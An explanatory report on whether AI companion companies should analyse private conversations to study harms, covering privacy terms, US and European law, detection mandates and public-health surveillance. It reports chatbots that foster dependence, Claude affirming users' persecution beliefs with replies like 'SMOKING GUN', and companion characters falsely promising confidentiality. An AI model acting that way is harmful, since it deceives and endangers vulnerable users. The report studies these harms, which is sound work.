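# Should AI companions mine confidential conversations to study population-level harms?

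## What it means to study harm through private conversations

An AI companion is a chatbot that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some, such as Replika and Character.AI, are sold for that purpose, but many people use general assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude in the same way. Users tell them about suicidal thoughts, violent partners, debts and loneliness, and the companies that run these chatbots often keep the conversations. Conversation mining is the automated analysis of many users' conversations to find patterns. It could reveal population-level harms, which researchers describe by their frequency, spread or trend across many people rather than by who suffers them. People disagree about whether anyone should do this, because many users expected privacy when they confided.

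### Five uses of one disclosure

Dana, an invented user, works nights, lives alone and talks to her AI companion after most shifts. At 2 a.m. one night, she writes that she is planning to hurt herself. She has told nobody else. The company that runs the companion can use her message in at least five ways.

The obvious one is the reply, which is what Dana wrote for. Replies vary a good deal in quality. In *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) asked three mental health support workers to set the standard for a good response, then tested six models on more than 7,400 scripted conversations about depression, psychosis and domestic abuse. When five signs of distress appeared together in one message, four of the models met the standard in 26 to 59% of conversations. When the same signs were spread across 21 turns of everyday talk,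 those four met it in only 3 to 6%. Two Claude models did much better, meeting it in 59 to 87% of the conversations where the signs were spread out.

The company can also intervene in her case. When software flags the conversation, the company can show her a crisis line, send the exchange to a human reviewer or, as the most drastic step, alert someone who can reach her. Peart and colleagues note that a New York law in force since November 2025 obliges companies that make companion chatbots to take reasonable steps to spot suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services.

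The company can also use Dana's words to train its next model, and her remarks about sleeplessness to choose which products to advertise to her. Finally, it can count her message in a statistic on how many users described a plan for self-harm that month.

Conversation mining uses private conversations to produce statistics about harm. It doesn't help the people it counts at the time, and it doesn't need to know who they are. It differs from intervening to help a particular person more in purpose than in technology. A program that can include someone in a count can usually identify that person too, so a company that builds it for one purpose can also use it for the other.

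### Harms that users report and harms that chatbots cause

Dana's conversations might reveal something about the world around her. Perhaps a partner hits her, or she owes money to an illegal lender, or some pills she bought made two friends ill. If a few hundred users in one city mention similar pills in the same week, the health department could learn of the problem from a count before laboratory results arrive. But hospitals, police forces, debt advisers and household surveys also gather evidence on these harms, so mining conversations is justified only if it detects them earlier or reaches people the other sources miss. It could plausibly reach such people. Peart and colleagues cite a study of clinical screening interviews with a virtual human, in which participants who believed the interviewer was fully automated reported less fear of self-disclosure than those who believed they were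 dealing with a person.

The chatbot may also be doing the harm. It may have drawn Dana away from her friends, or agreed for weeks with her growing belief that colleagues are poisoning her. There is little evidence of this from outside the companies. Health Populi's *Most Psychologists Say Their Patients Use AI for Mental Health Support* (2026) reports on an American Psychological Association survey of 1,242 licensed US psychologists in April 2026. Of those surveyed, 36% said their patients were developing some dependency on a chatbot, and 15% said patients were developing distorted thinking or delusions. These are percentages of psychologists, not patients, and the survey does not cover people without a therapist.

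Asking users directly gives a closer measure of harm. In a late-2025 poll for the charity Mental Health UK, reported by Peart and colleagues, 11% of people who had used a chatbot for their mental health said it gave them harmful information about suicide, and 9% said it triggered thoughts of self-harm or suicide. In the same poll, 20% said it helped them avoid a possible crisis, so counting only harms would mislead. But people can report only what they have noticed. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) followed 18 Americans who relied on general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. Most had started with work or study tasks and drifted into personal matters. One said, "I don't think I actually realized it was happening", though her conversations over several months might have shown the change.

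Few harmful conversations with chatbots reach the public record. For *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched two databases that compile news reports of AI incidents. They looked for US cases in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm. For 2025, one database held six reports of individual cases and the other held three, but the researchers estimated that there were about 4 million such conversations that year. Much of the gap arises because newspapers cover deaths and lawsuits, while the estimate includes every conversation in which the chatbot responded badly. The estimate was possible only because OpenAI had published figures on its own users, which the researchers had to extrapolate to every other company's products. Google had released no comparable figure for Gemini by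 May 2026.

The argument for mining conversations depends on the kind of harm. A company may hold useful records about debt or contaminated drugs, but it isn't responsible for those problems, and others can study them without it. With dependence or delusion, the company made the product involved, holds nearly all the evidence and has a commercial reason to leave it unread. This makes the study more urgent, but it also makes the company a poor choice to carry it out unsupervised.

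### How the analysis works

The older of two basic methods is to classify and count. An analyst picks a category, such as "the user describes a plan to harm herself", and people label a set of conversations by hand according to whether they fit it. A program, now often a language model with written instructions, labels the same set, and the analyst checks how often the two agree before running the program on a much larger sample. The analyst then divides the number of flagged conversations by a total. Mengesha and colleagues propose a fixed form for the question, so that nobody can leave the total out: among a given group with a given exposure, how many of a given event occur in a given period? In their own case, the share of US conversations seeking support for thoughts of self-harm that were handled badly fell from about 60% in 2024 to about a third in 2025. The count alone would have suggested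 that the product was getting worse, because their estimate of badly handled conversations rose from 2.4 million to 4 million while the total rose from 4 million to 12 million. OpenAI's published figures on suicidal talk among its weekly users are also counts of this type. The weakness of the method is that it finds only what the analyst thought to look for.

An analyst who summarises and groups conversations, by contrast, doesn't need to choose a category in advance. A language model writes a line or two about each conversation, without names, such as "user on night shifts describes exhaustion and a plan for self-harm". Another program converts each summary into a list of numbers, giving similar numbers to summaries with similar meanings, and groups the summaries whose numbers are close. A model then writes a title and description for each group, which the analyst reads along with the group's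 size. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, studies how people use it with a system that follows this general plan and adds protections along the way. This method can reveal a harm nobody has named yet, such as a new kind of fraud that hundreds of users describe in different words. The counts are less reliable, however, because group boundaries move when the analyst changes the settings, and a passing remark in a long conversation about recipes may never reach the summary. An analyst can use both methods in turn, grouping to discover a problem and counting to track it.

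Three terms recur in arguments about either method. De-identification means removing names and other details that point to a person. It does not guarantee anonymity, because a reader from Dana's town may still recognise the night-shift radiographer whose brother drowned last spring, even with her name removed. Aggregation means reporting only totals or descriptions that cover many people, which protects Dana far better in a group of ten thousand than in a group of four. Secondary use means using data for a purpose other than the one the person gave it for. Training, advertising and conversation mining have different aims, but all are secondary uses of Dana's message because she wrote it to get an answer.

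### How many people confide in chatbots

Survey estimates for adults range from about a tenth to more than a third, mainly because the surveys asked different groups different questions. The lowest figure comes from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), which reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults conducted between 17 and 23 February 2026. One in ten said they used chatbots for emotional support, rising to one in five among adults under 30 (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). The share of all adults who used chatbots for companionship was 4% (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026).

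Estimates are higher when surveys ask a broader question. *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026) found that 27% of US adult internet users have significant social or emotional interactions with AI, and that a third of this group consider the chatbot a friend. According to Kim (2026), writing for the Korean news site iNews24, the pollsters interviewed about 4,000 adults in May 2026 and drew a sample of 1,000 regular AI users from them. British figures are higher still. Peart and colleagues cite a survey of 2,028 people, 33% of whom had used AI assistants for emotional support, companionship or social conversation, and a Mental Health UK poll of 2,000 adults, 37% of whom had used a chatbot at least occasionally for their mental health or wellbeing. Two thirds of that 37% had used a general-purpose assistant rather than a dedicated mental health app,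 so a study limited to companion apps would miss many of these people.

The practice is growing quickly among young people. The research organisation RAND found that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had sought mental health advice from a chatbot, up from 13.1% a year earlier, and that most of them had told no one (The Washington Times, 2026). HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 Young People Turn to AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that the survey covered 1,009 people in November 2025. Slashdot's *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) describes an international Gallup survey of more than 16,000 young people, in which 33% said they had an AI companion.

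People in severe psychological distress are more likely than others to confide in AI. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI turned to it for help with their mental health, compared with almost half of those in severe distress. This makes records of these conversations especially interesting to public health researchers, but also especially sensitive.

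### Confidential in feeling, seldom in law

A chatbot does not look shocked or gossip to people the user knows. One participant told Vecchione and colleagues, "I feel no shame or judgment when I am using this chatbot." The researchers found that people expected privacy that the law did not protect.

If Dana had confided in a therapist in the United States, two bodies of law would have protected her. The first is privilege, the rule that keeps certain conversations out of court. The US Supreme Court recognised a privilege for psychotherapy in *Jaffee v. Redmond*, reasoning that treatment depends on confidentiality. Robbins, in *Against an AI Privilege*, argues that this privilege does not cover chatbots. Every recognised privilege, he says, requires a trusting human relationship, a listener with an enforceable duty of secrecy, a conversation for the protected purpose and a public benefit that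 outweighs the lost evidence. A chatbot has no licence that a board could take away, and its owner can rewrite the privacy terms. Robbins still wants legislatures to write confidentiality rules for mental health uses of chatbots, with limits on how long companies keep these conversations and what else they use them for.

A federal judge in New York soon adopted part of this reasoning. In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) ruled in February that prosecutors could read a fraud defendant's exchanges with Claude. Citing Robbins, he wrote that no trusting human relationship could exist between a user and such a platform. He added that the defendant could not reasonably have expected confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on conversations and disclose data to third parties. The case concerned legal advice, not therapy, but the point about human relationships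 applies to any privilege. Other courts have given users some protection. Foley's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) reports that a Texas court held that sharing material with ChatGPT does not automatically forfeit the protection for work done in preparation for a lawsuit. The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026) describes a New York state judge blocking a subpoena on similar grounds. That protection would not cover Dana, who was not preparing a lawsuit.

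The other protection is HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. It binds health insurers, most providers of care and the firms that handle patient data for them. According to guidance from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), it does not apply to health information that anyone else holds. Guidance from the US health department (HHS, 2016) gives the example of a woman who downloads an app and enters her blood glucose readings, which does not make the developer subject to HIPAA. Dana typed in something more serious, but her legal position is the same. HIPAA could well apply if her hospital had supplied the chatbot.

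### The dispute

Privilege and health-privacy law do little to settle the matter, so the argument is largely about what companies and researchers ought to do. People hold four competing views. Some think studying these conversations is a public-health duty, since the harms are real and the record already exists. Others think it betrays the confidence in which people spoke, even if no name ever leaks. A third group thinks that whether mining is right depends entirely on whether the user agreed to it. A fourth accepts mining without each user's agreement, provided that someone other than the company controls it. These groups differ over values, but they also make different assumptions about four factual questions: whether counts drawn from the conversations measure real harm, whether individuals stay hidden in the results, whether people would stop confiding once they knew, and whether the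 data would be used only for the purpose the company announced.

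## What companion companies do with conversations today

AI companion companies already have terms that let them reuse private conversations, mainly to train and improve their products. These terms are often broad enough to let the companies count harms for their own use, but the companies promise users little about who else would see the results. US regulators have started asking the companies what they know about harm, and nearly a dozen states now require them to look for signs of suicide risk in users' messages.

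### One message at Replika

Suppose Dana's companion is Replika, made by the US company Luka. Replika's *Privacy Policy* (March 2026 or later) describes what would happen to her 2 a.m. message. Luka first removes some identifying details and sends the text to another company's AI model, which generates the reply. Luka's contract bars that company from training its own models on the text. Automated systems check the message for signs of a crisis, with human review "where necessary", so that the app can show her a helpline. The text then stays in her history for up to 24 months, and photos, videos and voice messages stay for up to 12 months.

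Luka may also take "small portions" of users' messages, anonymise them immediately and use them to train its safety software and "enhance chatbot performance". It may aggregate data from messages to analyse how people use the app and how well it works. These terms would easily allow Luka to count users in crisis each month, but they may not allow it to publish the count. Luka says the anonymised data "is used only internally", and its list of recipients does not include researchers. The company could therefore learn a great deal about harm among its users without telling anyone.

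Luka relies on "legitimate interests" under European data protection law for this kind of analysis. This legal basis lets a company use personal data for its own purposes without asking, as long as the person's rights do not outweigh those purposes. Replika users in Europe can object, and Luka promises to stop unless it has compelling legal grounds to continue. It keeps personal data collected for the analysis for up to a year.

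The policy is weakest on sensitive information. Luka asks users not to mention their health, although its website asks new visitors what is on their mind lately. It treats anyone who continues to mention their health after seeing the notice as having given explicit consent. Luka also says it processes sensitive information "solely" to generate replies and run the app's core functions, but it does not exclude sensitive messages from the portions of conversations it takes for training. SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique, a French university law clinic, and BEUC, the European consumer organisation, noted a similar contradiction in Replika's terms in a 2026 report. This matters here because researchers studying harm would most want to read the sensitive messages.

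Luka's promises have also changed. In a policy that was online in February 2023, the company told users that Replika conversations "are not shared with any other company or service" (Replika, 2023). It also said that year that it hosted and trained its own models. Replika now passes users' messages to outside firms, including those of anyone who joined because of that promise.

### Character.AI, Snapchat and Nomi

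Character.AI lets people talk to characters that users have created, and reports more than 20 million monthly users. Its terms are looser than Replika's. *No license required* (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026), a report for two US consumer groups, quotes the company's claim to a right to "commercialize and otherwise use" everything users submit. Terms.Law (2026), a website that publishes automated assessments of company policies, summarizes the version in force since 1 July 2026. It says the company may use chats to train models, tailor advertising and draw inferences about the user, and sets no fixed period for deleting the chats. Character.AI also asks users to leave out sensitive information. If they include it anyway, the company may share it with third parties for "a Business purpose", though not with advertisers, according to SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC.

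Accounts differ on whether users can opt out of training. Hengesbach and Winters found no way to do so in January 2026, but DeleteMe, a company that sells privacy services, describes a setting called "Improve the Model for Everyone" that users can switch off. The likeliest explanation is that the option depends on where users live. BAA Atlas' *Does Character.AI train on your data?* (2026), a guide to the company's terms, lists a documented opt-out only for users in the European Economic Area and the UK. DeleteMe notes that Character.AI may still use the data of people who opt out to improve search, recommendations and the software that detects unsafe content. Of these three uses, the last is the closest to conversation mining.

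The characters may well have told users something different. Hengesbach and Winters held long conversations with five of the most popular "therapist" and "psychiatrist" characters and asked each whether it would share what they had told it. All five replied that the conversation was confidential. One answered, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." A notice at the bottom of the screen warns users to treat everything a character says as fiction, but a person in distress is more likely to remember the promise. So the company's product creates an expectation of privacy that its legal terms contradict. That makes it hard to defend conversation mining by arguing that these users knew the terms.

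Snapchat, a messaging app popular with teenagers, includes a chatbot called My AI. Its owner, Snap, says it doesn't process private messages between two users for any purpose. Snap does use conversations with My AI to improve its models and to target content and advertising. SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC found that Snap does not point out this difference when a user starts a conversation with My AI.

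*The Governance of Intimacy* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared the April 2023 privacy policy of Nomi, a smaller companion app, with those of its competitors. In it, the company says it collects information that users provide or the service generates, but doesn't list the categories. It is more generous about deletion, and promises to erase data immediately.

None of these companies makes the study of harm a central part of its terms. Companies that offer general assistants can be more open about research. In its *Europe privacy policy* (2026), updated in June, OpenAI reserves the right to aggregate or de-identify personal data "to conduct research". That gives users notice, but the phrase is general enough to cover studies of subjects as different as spelling and suicide risk.

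### How typical these terms are

Hundreds of companies may hold conversations of this kind. In October 2025, Brigham, Qin and Kohno searched Apple's and Google's app stores for "AI Companion", "AI Girlfriend" and "AI Boyfriend" and found 881 listings (*Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem*, 2026). After removing duplicates and anything that did not offer an ongoing social character, they had 489 distinct apps. They left out general assistants such as ChatGPT, so the total number of products in which people confide is higher.

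One of the researchers then tried 30 of the apps in December: the ten most reviewed, ten chosen at random from the rest of the top tenth, and ten from the remaining 90%. The researcher signed up for each app, held a conversation from a nine-message script that included a disclosure about mental health, and tried to delete the chats and the account. Brigham and colleagues identified three privacy risks: exposure of highly sensitive data, a mismatch between what users expect and what companies do, and the linking of this data to biometric records or government identity documents. The third risk matters for any plan to study users anonymously, because a company that has checked a user's identity card may be able to connect the user's name to what they confided. The method showed only what a user sees on the screen, not what happens on a company's servers.

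Small apps also disappear. Of the 881 listings, 31 had gone from the stores before the researchers finished classifying them, and nobody outside the companies knows what happened to the conversations. Replika, Character.AI and Nomi all reserve the right to pass user data to a buyer. A study of harms that relied on a few large companies would miss most of these apps, including the ones whose records are most likely to be transferred to a new owner.

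Zhan and colleagues looked more closely at the legal terms of six romantic platforms, three Western (Replika, Nomi and Ani, a character on Elon Musk's Grok) and three Chinese (Maoxiang, Zhumengdao and Xingye). Two researchers independently coded each privacy policy and terms of service, and the team settled doubtful cases by discussion. All six platforms' terms allow training on what users write, but only three let users refuse. Grok has a switch in its settings, Zhumengdao requires users to contact the company, and Maoxiang offers both. The researchers argue that even these opt-outs mean little, because the companies also claim broad and lasting licences over users' content. That may go too far, since a regulator can hold a company to an opt-out it advertises. But the licences do make it hard to work out what rights users have. Replika's terms of service, for instance, include a "perpetual,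 irrevocable, and sublicensable" licence, while its privacy policy promises deletion.

In *AI Companions* (2026), a July policy brief from the AI Accountability Lab, researchers at Trinity College Dublin examined five apps chosen from a survey of 130: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. They counted 276 dark patterns, design choices that steer users towards what benefits the company. Some encourage disclosure, such as Replika's "diary", which nudges users towards particular topics and more personal conversation. All five companies mention using people's data to train AI, but the researchers found no clear and valid legal basis for it. Linky and Nomi state that they may use personal data for "any purpose", which conflicts with the European rule that companies must specify their purposes. HiWaifu does not make clear whether it may share conversations with third parties.

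For each use of personal data, European law requires a company to have a legal basis, such as the person's consent, the need to carry out a contract, a legal obligation or the company's legitimate interests. A company with no legal basis for processing users' messages therefore has none for studying them. In May 2025, the Italian data protection authority fined Luka €5 million over Replika. According to SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC, the regulator objected that the company had not identified a legal basis for processing users' data, had an inadequate privacy policy and did too little to check users' ages.

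Companies cite different legal grounds for using conversations. Character.AI says that training its models on conversations serves its legitimate interests. Replika says that letting a companion learn from a user's conversations is part of its contract with the user. European law gives users a right to object to processing based on legitimate interests, but not to processing that a contract makes necessary. The AI Accountability Lab doubts that Replika's approach is lawful, because the company could serve a user without training a model on her words. The same objection would apply to conversation mining. Dana's companion can reply to her without anyone including her in a statistic, so a company would have to rely on its legitimate interests or ask her permission. Because her message concerns her health, European law also requires a further justification, such as explicit consent, unless the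 company has truly anonymised the message.

### What researchers have been able to study

Most of what outsiders know about companion users comes from sources other than chat logs. Brigham and colleagues list twelve earlier studies of people who use chatbots for companionship. These relied mainly on Reddit posts, app reviews, interviews and surveys, and only two drew on chat logs. In one, a randomised controlled study, 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with OpenAI's GPT-4. The people who used it more ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. The other linked steady use of Character.AI with lower wellbeing, especially among people who relied on chatbots in place of human support.

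These results show that conversation records can add to what people report about themselves, but not what a company would find in its full archive. The 981 participants volunteered for a study, unlike Dana, and volunteers may differ from people who talk to a companion alone at night. A company could study all its users, including those who would never answer a survey. Among the makers of general assistants, OpenAI has published figures on suicidal talk among its users, and Anthropic has run a pilot with outside researchers. Replika, by contrast, promises to keep anonymised data internal. This protects users from outsiders, but it also shields the company from outside checks on whether its product is harming users.

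### The Federal Trade Commission's questions

In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots for harm, particularly to children and teenagers, and how they use what people tell them. The companies were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The commissioners voted 3–0 to issue the orders under a power that lets the agency study an industry without investigating a particular offence.

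The questions in the FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* are much more detailed than the announcement. The agency told each company to describe every assessment of "negative impacts" since its product's launch. It defined an assessment as any detection, measurement or analysis of their "prevalence or severity", which is close to a definition of research on population-level harm. Each company had to say whether it found the harms with automated classifiers, human reviewers or a complaint system, and what qualifications the people involved had. The agency also asked for all research, however old, on possible links between the product and harm, including the number and ages of the subjects, the methods and the findings. A company that had privately mined its users' conversations and found that its chatbot made some of them worse would have to tell the FTC.

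The FTC also asked what summaries or inferences each company draws from conversations and why, how long it keeps them, and who can see or buy them. It asked what the company does to record and audit access, and requested any privacy impact assessments. A company that monitors conversations carefully for harm will have more to report about harm, but it will also have more to justify in its answers to these privacy questions.

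The orders have limits as a tool for uncovering harm. The FTC told companies to answer from information they already held, so a company that had never looked for dependence or delusion among its users could say so and would not have to start looking. The agency reports confidential business information only in aggregate or anonymous form, so the public may learn less than the regulator does. The orders cover the largest general assistants, but Character Technologies is the only one of the seven recipients known mainly for companions. The recipients do not include Luka or the makers of Nomi, Linky or Paradot.

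### State laws that require detection

Nearly a dozen US states passed suicide-detection laws for companion chatbots in 2025 and 2026, Hanson reports in *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, an article for the Future of Privacy Forum. The laws require operators to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm in conversations and refer the user to help such as the 988 crisis line. State attorneys general generally enforce them, and California, New Hampshire, Oregon and Washington also let individuals sue.

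Most of these laws require operators to report aggregate figures on how often they referred users to crisis services, typically to a state agency or on their own websites. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, provides for an annual report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Such laws in effect require a limited form of conversation mining, since a company can't count its referrals without having software examine everyone's messages. The state receives only the totals, which contain nothing about who the users were and little about what troubled them or whether the chatbot had made things worse.

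Referral counts will depend heavily on how each company detects risk. Several states require "evidence-based methods", while Connecticut's SB 5 refers to "clinical best practices and expertise". Hanson knows of no highly accurate method that works at scale outside clinical settings. Language models do fairly well when someone states a plan outright but are inconsistent with vaguer remarks. In one test, a user wrote that they had been wondering about death lately, but not about how or when it would happen. The chatbot treated this as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources. A referral count would omit that user, while a company with more sensitive software would report a higher number and might look more dangerous as a result.

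A duty to detect can also conflict with privacy law. When software labels Dana's message as a sign of suicidal thinking, the company creates new information about her mental health, even if she never mentioned a diagnosis. Washington's My Health My Data Act and Connecticut's privacy law heavily restrict the use of such inferred health information, yet both states also require chatbot operators to respond to suicide risk. Oregon's SB 1546 adds to the difficulty by extending detection to a user's "intent" to harm herself, which a company often has to infer from indirect signs.

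Consent rules make the conflict worse. Some newer laws, such as Vermont's H 814, require companies to obtain consent before they collect or share sensitive data, and let people withdraw it later. Suppose Dana agrees in March and changes her mind in June. If the company stops checking her messages, it may miss a crisis that a detection law requires it to catch, but if it continues, it is analysing her mental health after she told it not to. Lawmakers could resolve this part fairly easily by stating that the duty to detect overrides a refusal. Replika's policy already does something similar by relying on the company's legal obligations, rather than the user's consent, where the law requires safety features.

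Deciding what should happen to the record afterwards is harder. The company can add one to its total of referrals and keep nothing else about Dana. But it needs to keep some conversations to check its software against human labels, and even more to study whether its chatbot deepens despair over several months. These uses help future users more than they help Dana, so the case for overriding her refusal is weaker.

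Hanson warns, though, that if many people like Dana refuse, the training data could exclude the people whose risk the software is supposed to recognise. Removing names doesn't fully solve the problem. Other identifying details may provide context that a model needs, but leaving them in raises the chance that someone could recognise the writer. Hanson wants lawmakers to reconcile the two sets of rules, create clearer legal protection for companies that try to follow both, and consider having human reviewers check the cases that software is likely to miss. Human review might improve detection, but it would also mean that more strangers read what Dana wrote.

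## The public-health case for studying them

The state laws described above require companies to count how often they refer users to crisis lines. On the public-health view, that is far too little, because anyone who holds early evidence of widespread harm should study it. Reading conversations in bulk would, on this view, extend the public health surveillance that health departments have done since the nineteenth century. Public health surveillance is the continuous collection and analysis of health data in order to act on a population's health. It began with doctors' case reports and now covers cancer, road accidents and reactions to vaccines as well as infections.

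### How syndromic surveillance works

The closest precedent is syndromic surveillance, which uses early signs, such as complaints recorded in emergency departments, before a diagnosis is confirmed. When a patient arrives at a US emergency department, staff record the reason for the visit, and a diagnosis code follows later. The state or local health department sends a de-identified version of the record to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), usually within 24 hours of the visit. About 83% of US emergency departments take part.

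Analysts at the CDC then search the records for a set list of words and codes. They divide the number of matches by the number of visits for any reason, so that a rise in total visits doesn't look like a rise in overdoses. Pickens, Park and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Trends in Suspected Fentanyl-Involved Nonfatal Overdose Emergency Department Visits* and found 86,404 visits for overdoses of fentanyl, a powerful opioid, between October 2020 and March 2024. The rate rose from 1.4 per 10,000 visits to 3.5 in the summer of 2023, then fell to 2.9 by early 2024. It was highest among American Indian and Alaska Native patients, at 11.9 per 10,000 that summer. The researchers gave no separate figures for children under 15 because there were fewer than 20 cases a quarter. *Evaluation and enhancement of suspected opioid overdose definitions* explains that when officials have such figures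 within days, they can issue a health alert or send naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, to the places that need it.

The CDC tracks suicide attempts in the same way. *Emergency Department Visits for Suspected Suicide Attempts* (Singichetti, Cammack and colleagues, 2026) reports 833,335 such visits among 527 million between 2021 and 2025. Over that period, the share of visits involving a suspected attempt fell by 21% among patients aged 12 to 17 but rose by 15% among those aged 55 to 64, an increase that a public concerned about teenagers could easily have missed.

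But hospital records leave out many people. The hospitals in that study recorded about 166,000 visits for suspected suicide attempts in 2024, while an estimated 2.9 million Americans aged 12 or over reported attempting suicide that year. Some hospitals were missing from the study, but far too few to explain the difference. Most people who attempt suicide apparently never reach an emergency department, and some of them may tell a chatbot.

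Health agencies already monitor data from outside hospitals. The UK Health Security Agency checks anonymised records of ambulance calls, telephone health advice and online assessments every day, according to *Developing a syndromic surveillance tool to support the epidemiological investigation*. Typing symptoms into an online assessment is similar to typing them to a chatbot, except that the patient knows she is telling the health service.

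### Why health departments don't ask each patient

Nobody asks the man from the party for consent to be counted. US officials class this work as public health practice, which exempts it from the consent rules for research. The World Health Organization (WHO, 2017) also set out an ethical defence of it in the first international guidelines on the ethics of surveillance.

WHO argues that governments have a duty to protect the health of everyone within their borders, including undocumented workers and refugees, and therefore a duty to conduct surveillance, because they can't protect people without knowing who is ill and from what. Individuals have a duty to contribute because nearly everyone benefits from the results. WHO adds that, in practice, officials often can't ask a whole population for consent, and the data may become useless if too many people opt out. The people who refuse may also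 differ from those who agree in ways the analyst can't see. For example, if heavy drinkers were more likely to refuse, a register of liver disease would make drinking look safer than it is.

The duty to contribute applies only when officials need reliable and complete data and have protections in place. They must have a legitimate public health purpose, look for possible harms before surveillance begins, keep identifiable records secure and tell the affected communities what they find. They should not pass identifiable records to agencies likely to act against the people in them. WHO warns that HIV surveillance can become a tool of oppression where sex work is a crime, and that a register of lung disease is unacceptable if employers routinely dismiss the workers it identifies.

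These dangers persist in countries with well-established health departments. *Lessons learned from community engagement regarding phylodynamic research* describes research that uses genetic sequences from routine HIV tests to study how the virus spreads. It reports that the lack of consent is central to affected communities' objections, and that laws criminalising people with HIV increase the risk to them. A record of suicidal thoughts or drug use could expose a companion user to similar dangers.

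But workers exposed to toxic substances and residents of polluted areas have also demanded health surveillance, because officials could ignore their illnesses as long as nobody recorded them. People whose relatives became delusional after months with a chatbot may well make the same demand.

WHO's guidelines, which were not written for AI companions, allow officials to reuse data that doctors collected for treatment, provided that the other conditions hold. WHO found it unclear whether private companies were obliged to share data from phones and other personal devices with health officials. The case for studying companion conversations therefore applies the guidelines by analogy, and the analogy is stronger for some harms than for others. The users of one app are an unrepresentative sample of the people at risk from contaminated pills. But they are the whole population at risk from delusions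 that the app encourages, and the company may have records on all of them. WHO justifies proceeding without consent by the completeness of the data, and this argument is therefore much stronger when the chatbot is the suspected cause.

The history of HIV testing is also a reason to limit what a company may do with such a count. Early in the epidemic, researchers measured the spread of HIV through population surveys without telling participants their results. Ethicists accepted this while doctors had no treatment. Once treatment became available, the consensus changed, and guidelines now recommend giving results to people who consent to receive them and referring those who test positive for care. By the same reasoning, a company that can show Dana a helpline can't defend counting her in a statistic and doing nothing else.

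### What private disclosures have revealed

The best evidence that confidential conversations can inform policy comes from telephone helplines. *Mental health concerns during the COVID-19 pandemic as revealed by helpline calls* (Brülhart et al., 2021) uses records of about 8 million calls in 19 countries to compare the number of calls, and the topics helpline staff noted, before and during the pandemic. Calls peaked about six weeks after the initial outbreak, at 35% above the pre-pandemic level. Fear and loneliness accounted for most of the increase, while relationship problems, money, violence and suicidal thoughts were less common topics than before. After allowing for infection rates, the researchers found that suicide-related calls increased when governments tightened restrictions and decreased when they extended income support. A finance ministry could use that finding, which would be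 hard to obtain from hospital records.

The study has limits that would also apply to chatbots. Callers are not a random sample of the population, and one person may call many times. The number of answered calls depends partly on how many counsellors are on duty. A fall in calls about violence might mean less violence, or that victims couldn't phone while locked down with their abuser. The findings on lockdowns and income support are correlations, so other changes at the time may explain part of them.

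Smaller studies show how incomplete helpline records can be. For *Telephone Emergency Service 142 (TelefonSeelsorge) during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, 374 Austrian counsellors rated how often topics came up. They reported more talk of loneliness and mental health than before the pandemic, which fits the international result but relies on their memories. *Analysis of the Calls Received during the COVID-19 Lockdown* reports that psychologists in the Spanish region of Aragon answered 1,411 calls during lockdown but registered only 598. Anxiety was the most common reason for calling, given by 60.8% of men and 49.5% of women. A companion company can store every word of its users' conversations, so its records don't have these gaps and are better evidence. Mining them is also more intrusive, because it starts from what users wrote, whereas Brülhart and colleagues needed only the topic of each call.

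Anthropic has shown what a company can learn from users' conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 to find out how often a conversation might lead someone to hold false beliefs, make moral judgments that are not really their own, or act against their values. They call this disempowerment. Since a transcript seldom shows what someone values, they mainly measured the potential for it.

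A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then graded the rest from "none" to "severe" for each type of distortion, and for warning signs such as dependence on the chatbot or a personal crisis. The researchers also used the summarise-and-group method described earlier to study common patterns without reading the conversations. On a test set, more than 95% of the model's grades fell within one step of a human's. That is a lenient standard on a four-step scale, and any grading error affects the rates that follow.

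About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) showed severe potential for distorted beliefs. The researchers calculate that at that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. About one in 300 conversations showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for at least one type of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

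The summaries describe one group of conversations in which users suspected that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were persecuting them, and Claude treated glitches and coincidences as proof, with replies such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". In another group, users sent romantic partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then immediately regretted sending them. Recurring phrases included "it wasn't me".

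Two of the findings are especially useful to the public-health case. Most users who had apparently adopted a false belief and acted on it expressed no regret, so a survey asking whether a chatbot had harmed them would probably have missed them. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, so a company that judged its product by customer satisfaction would have counted them as successes.

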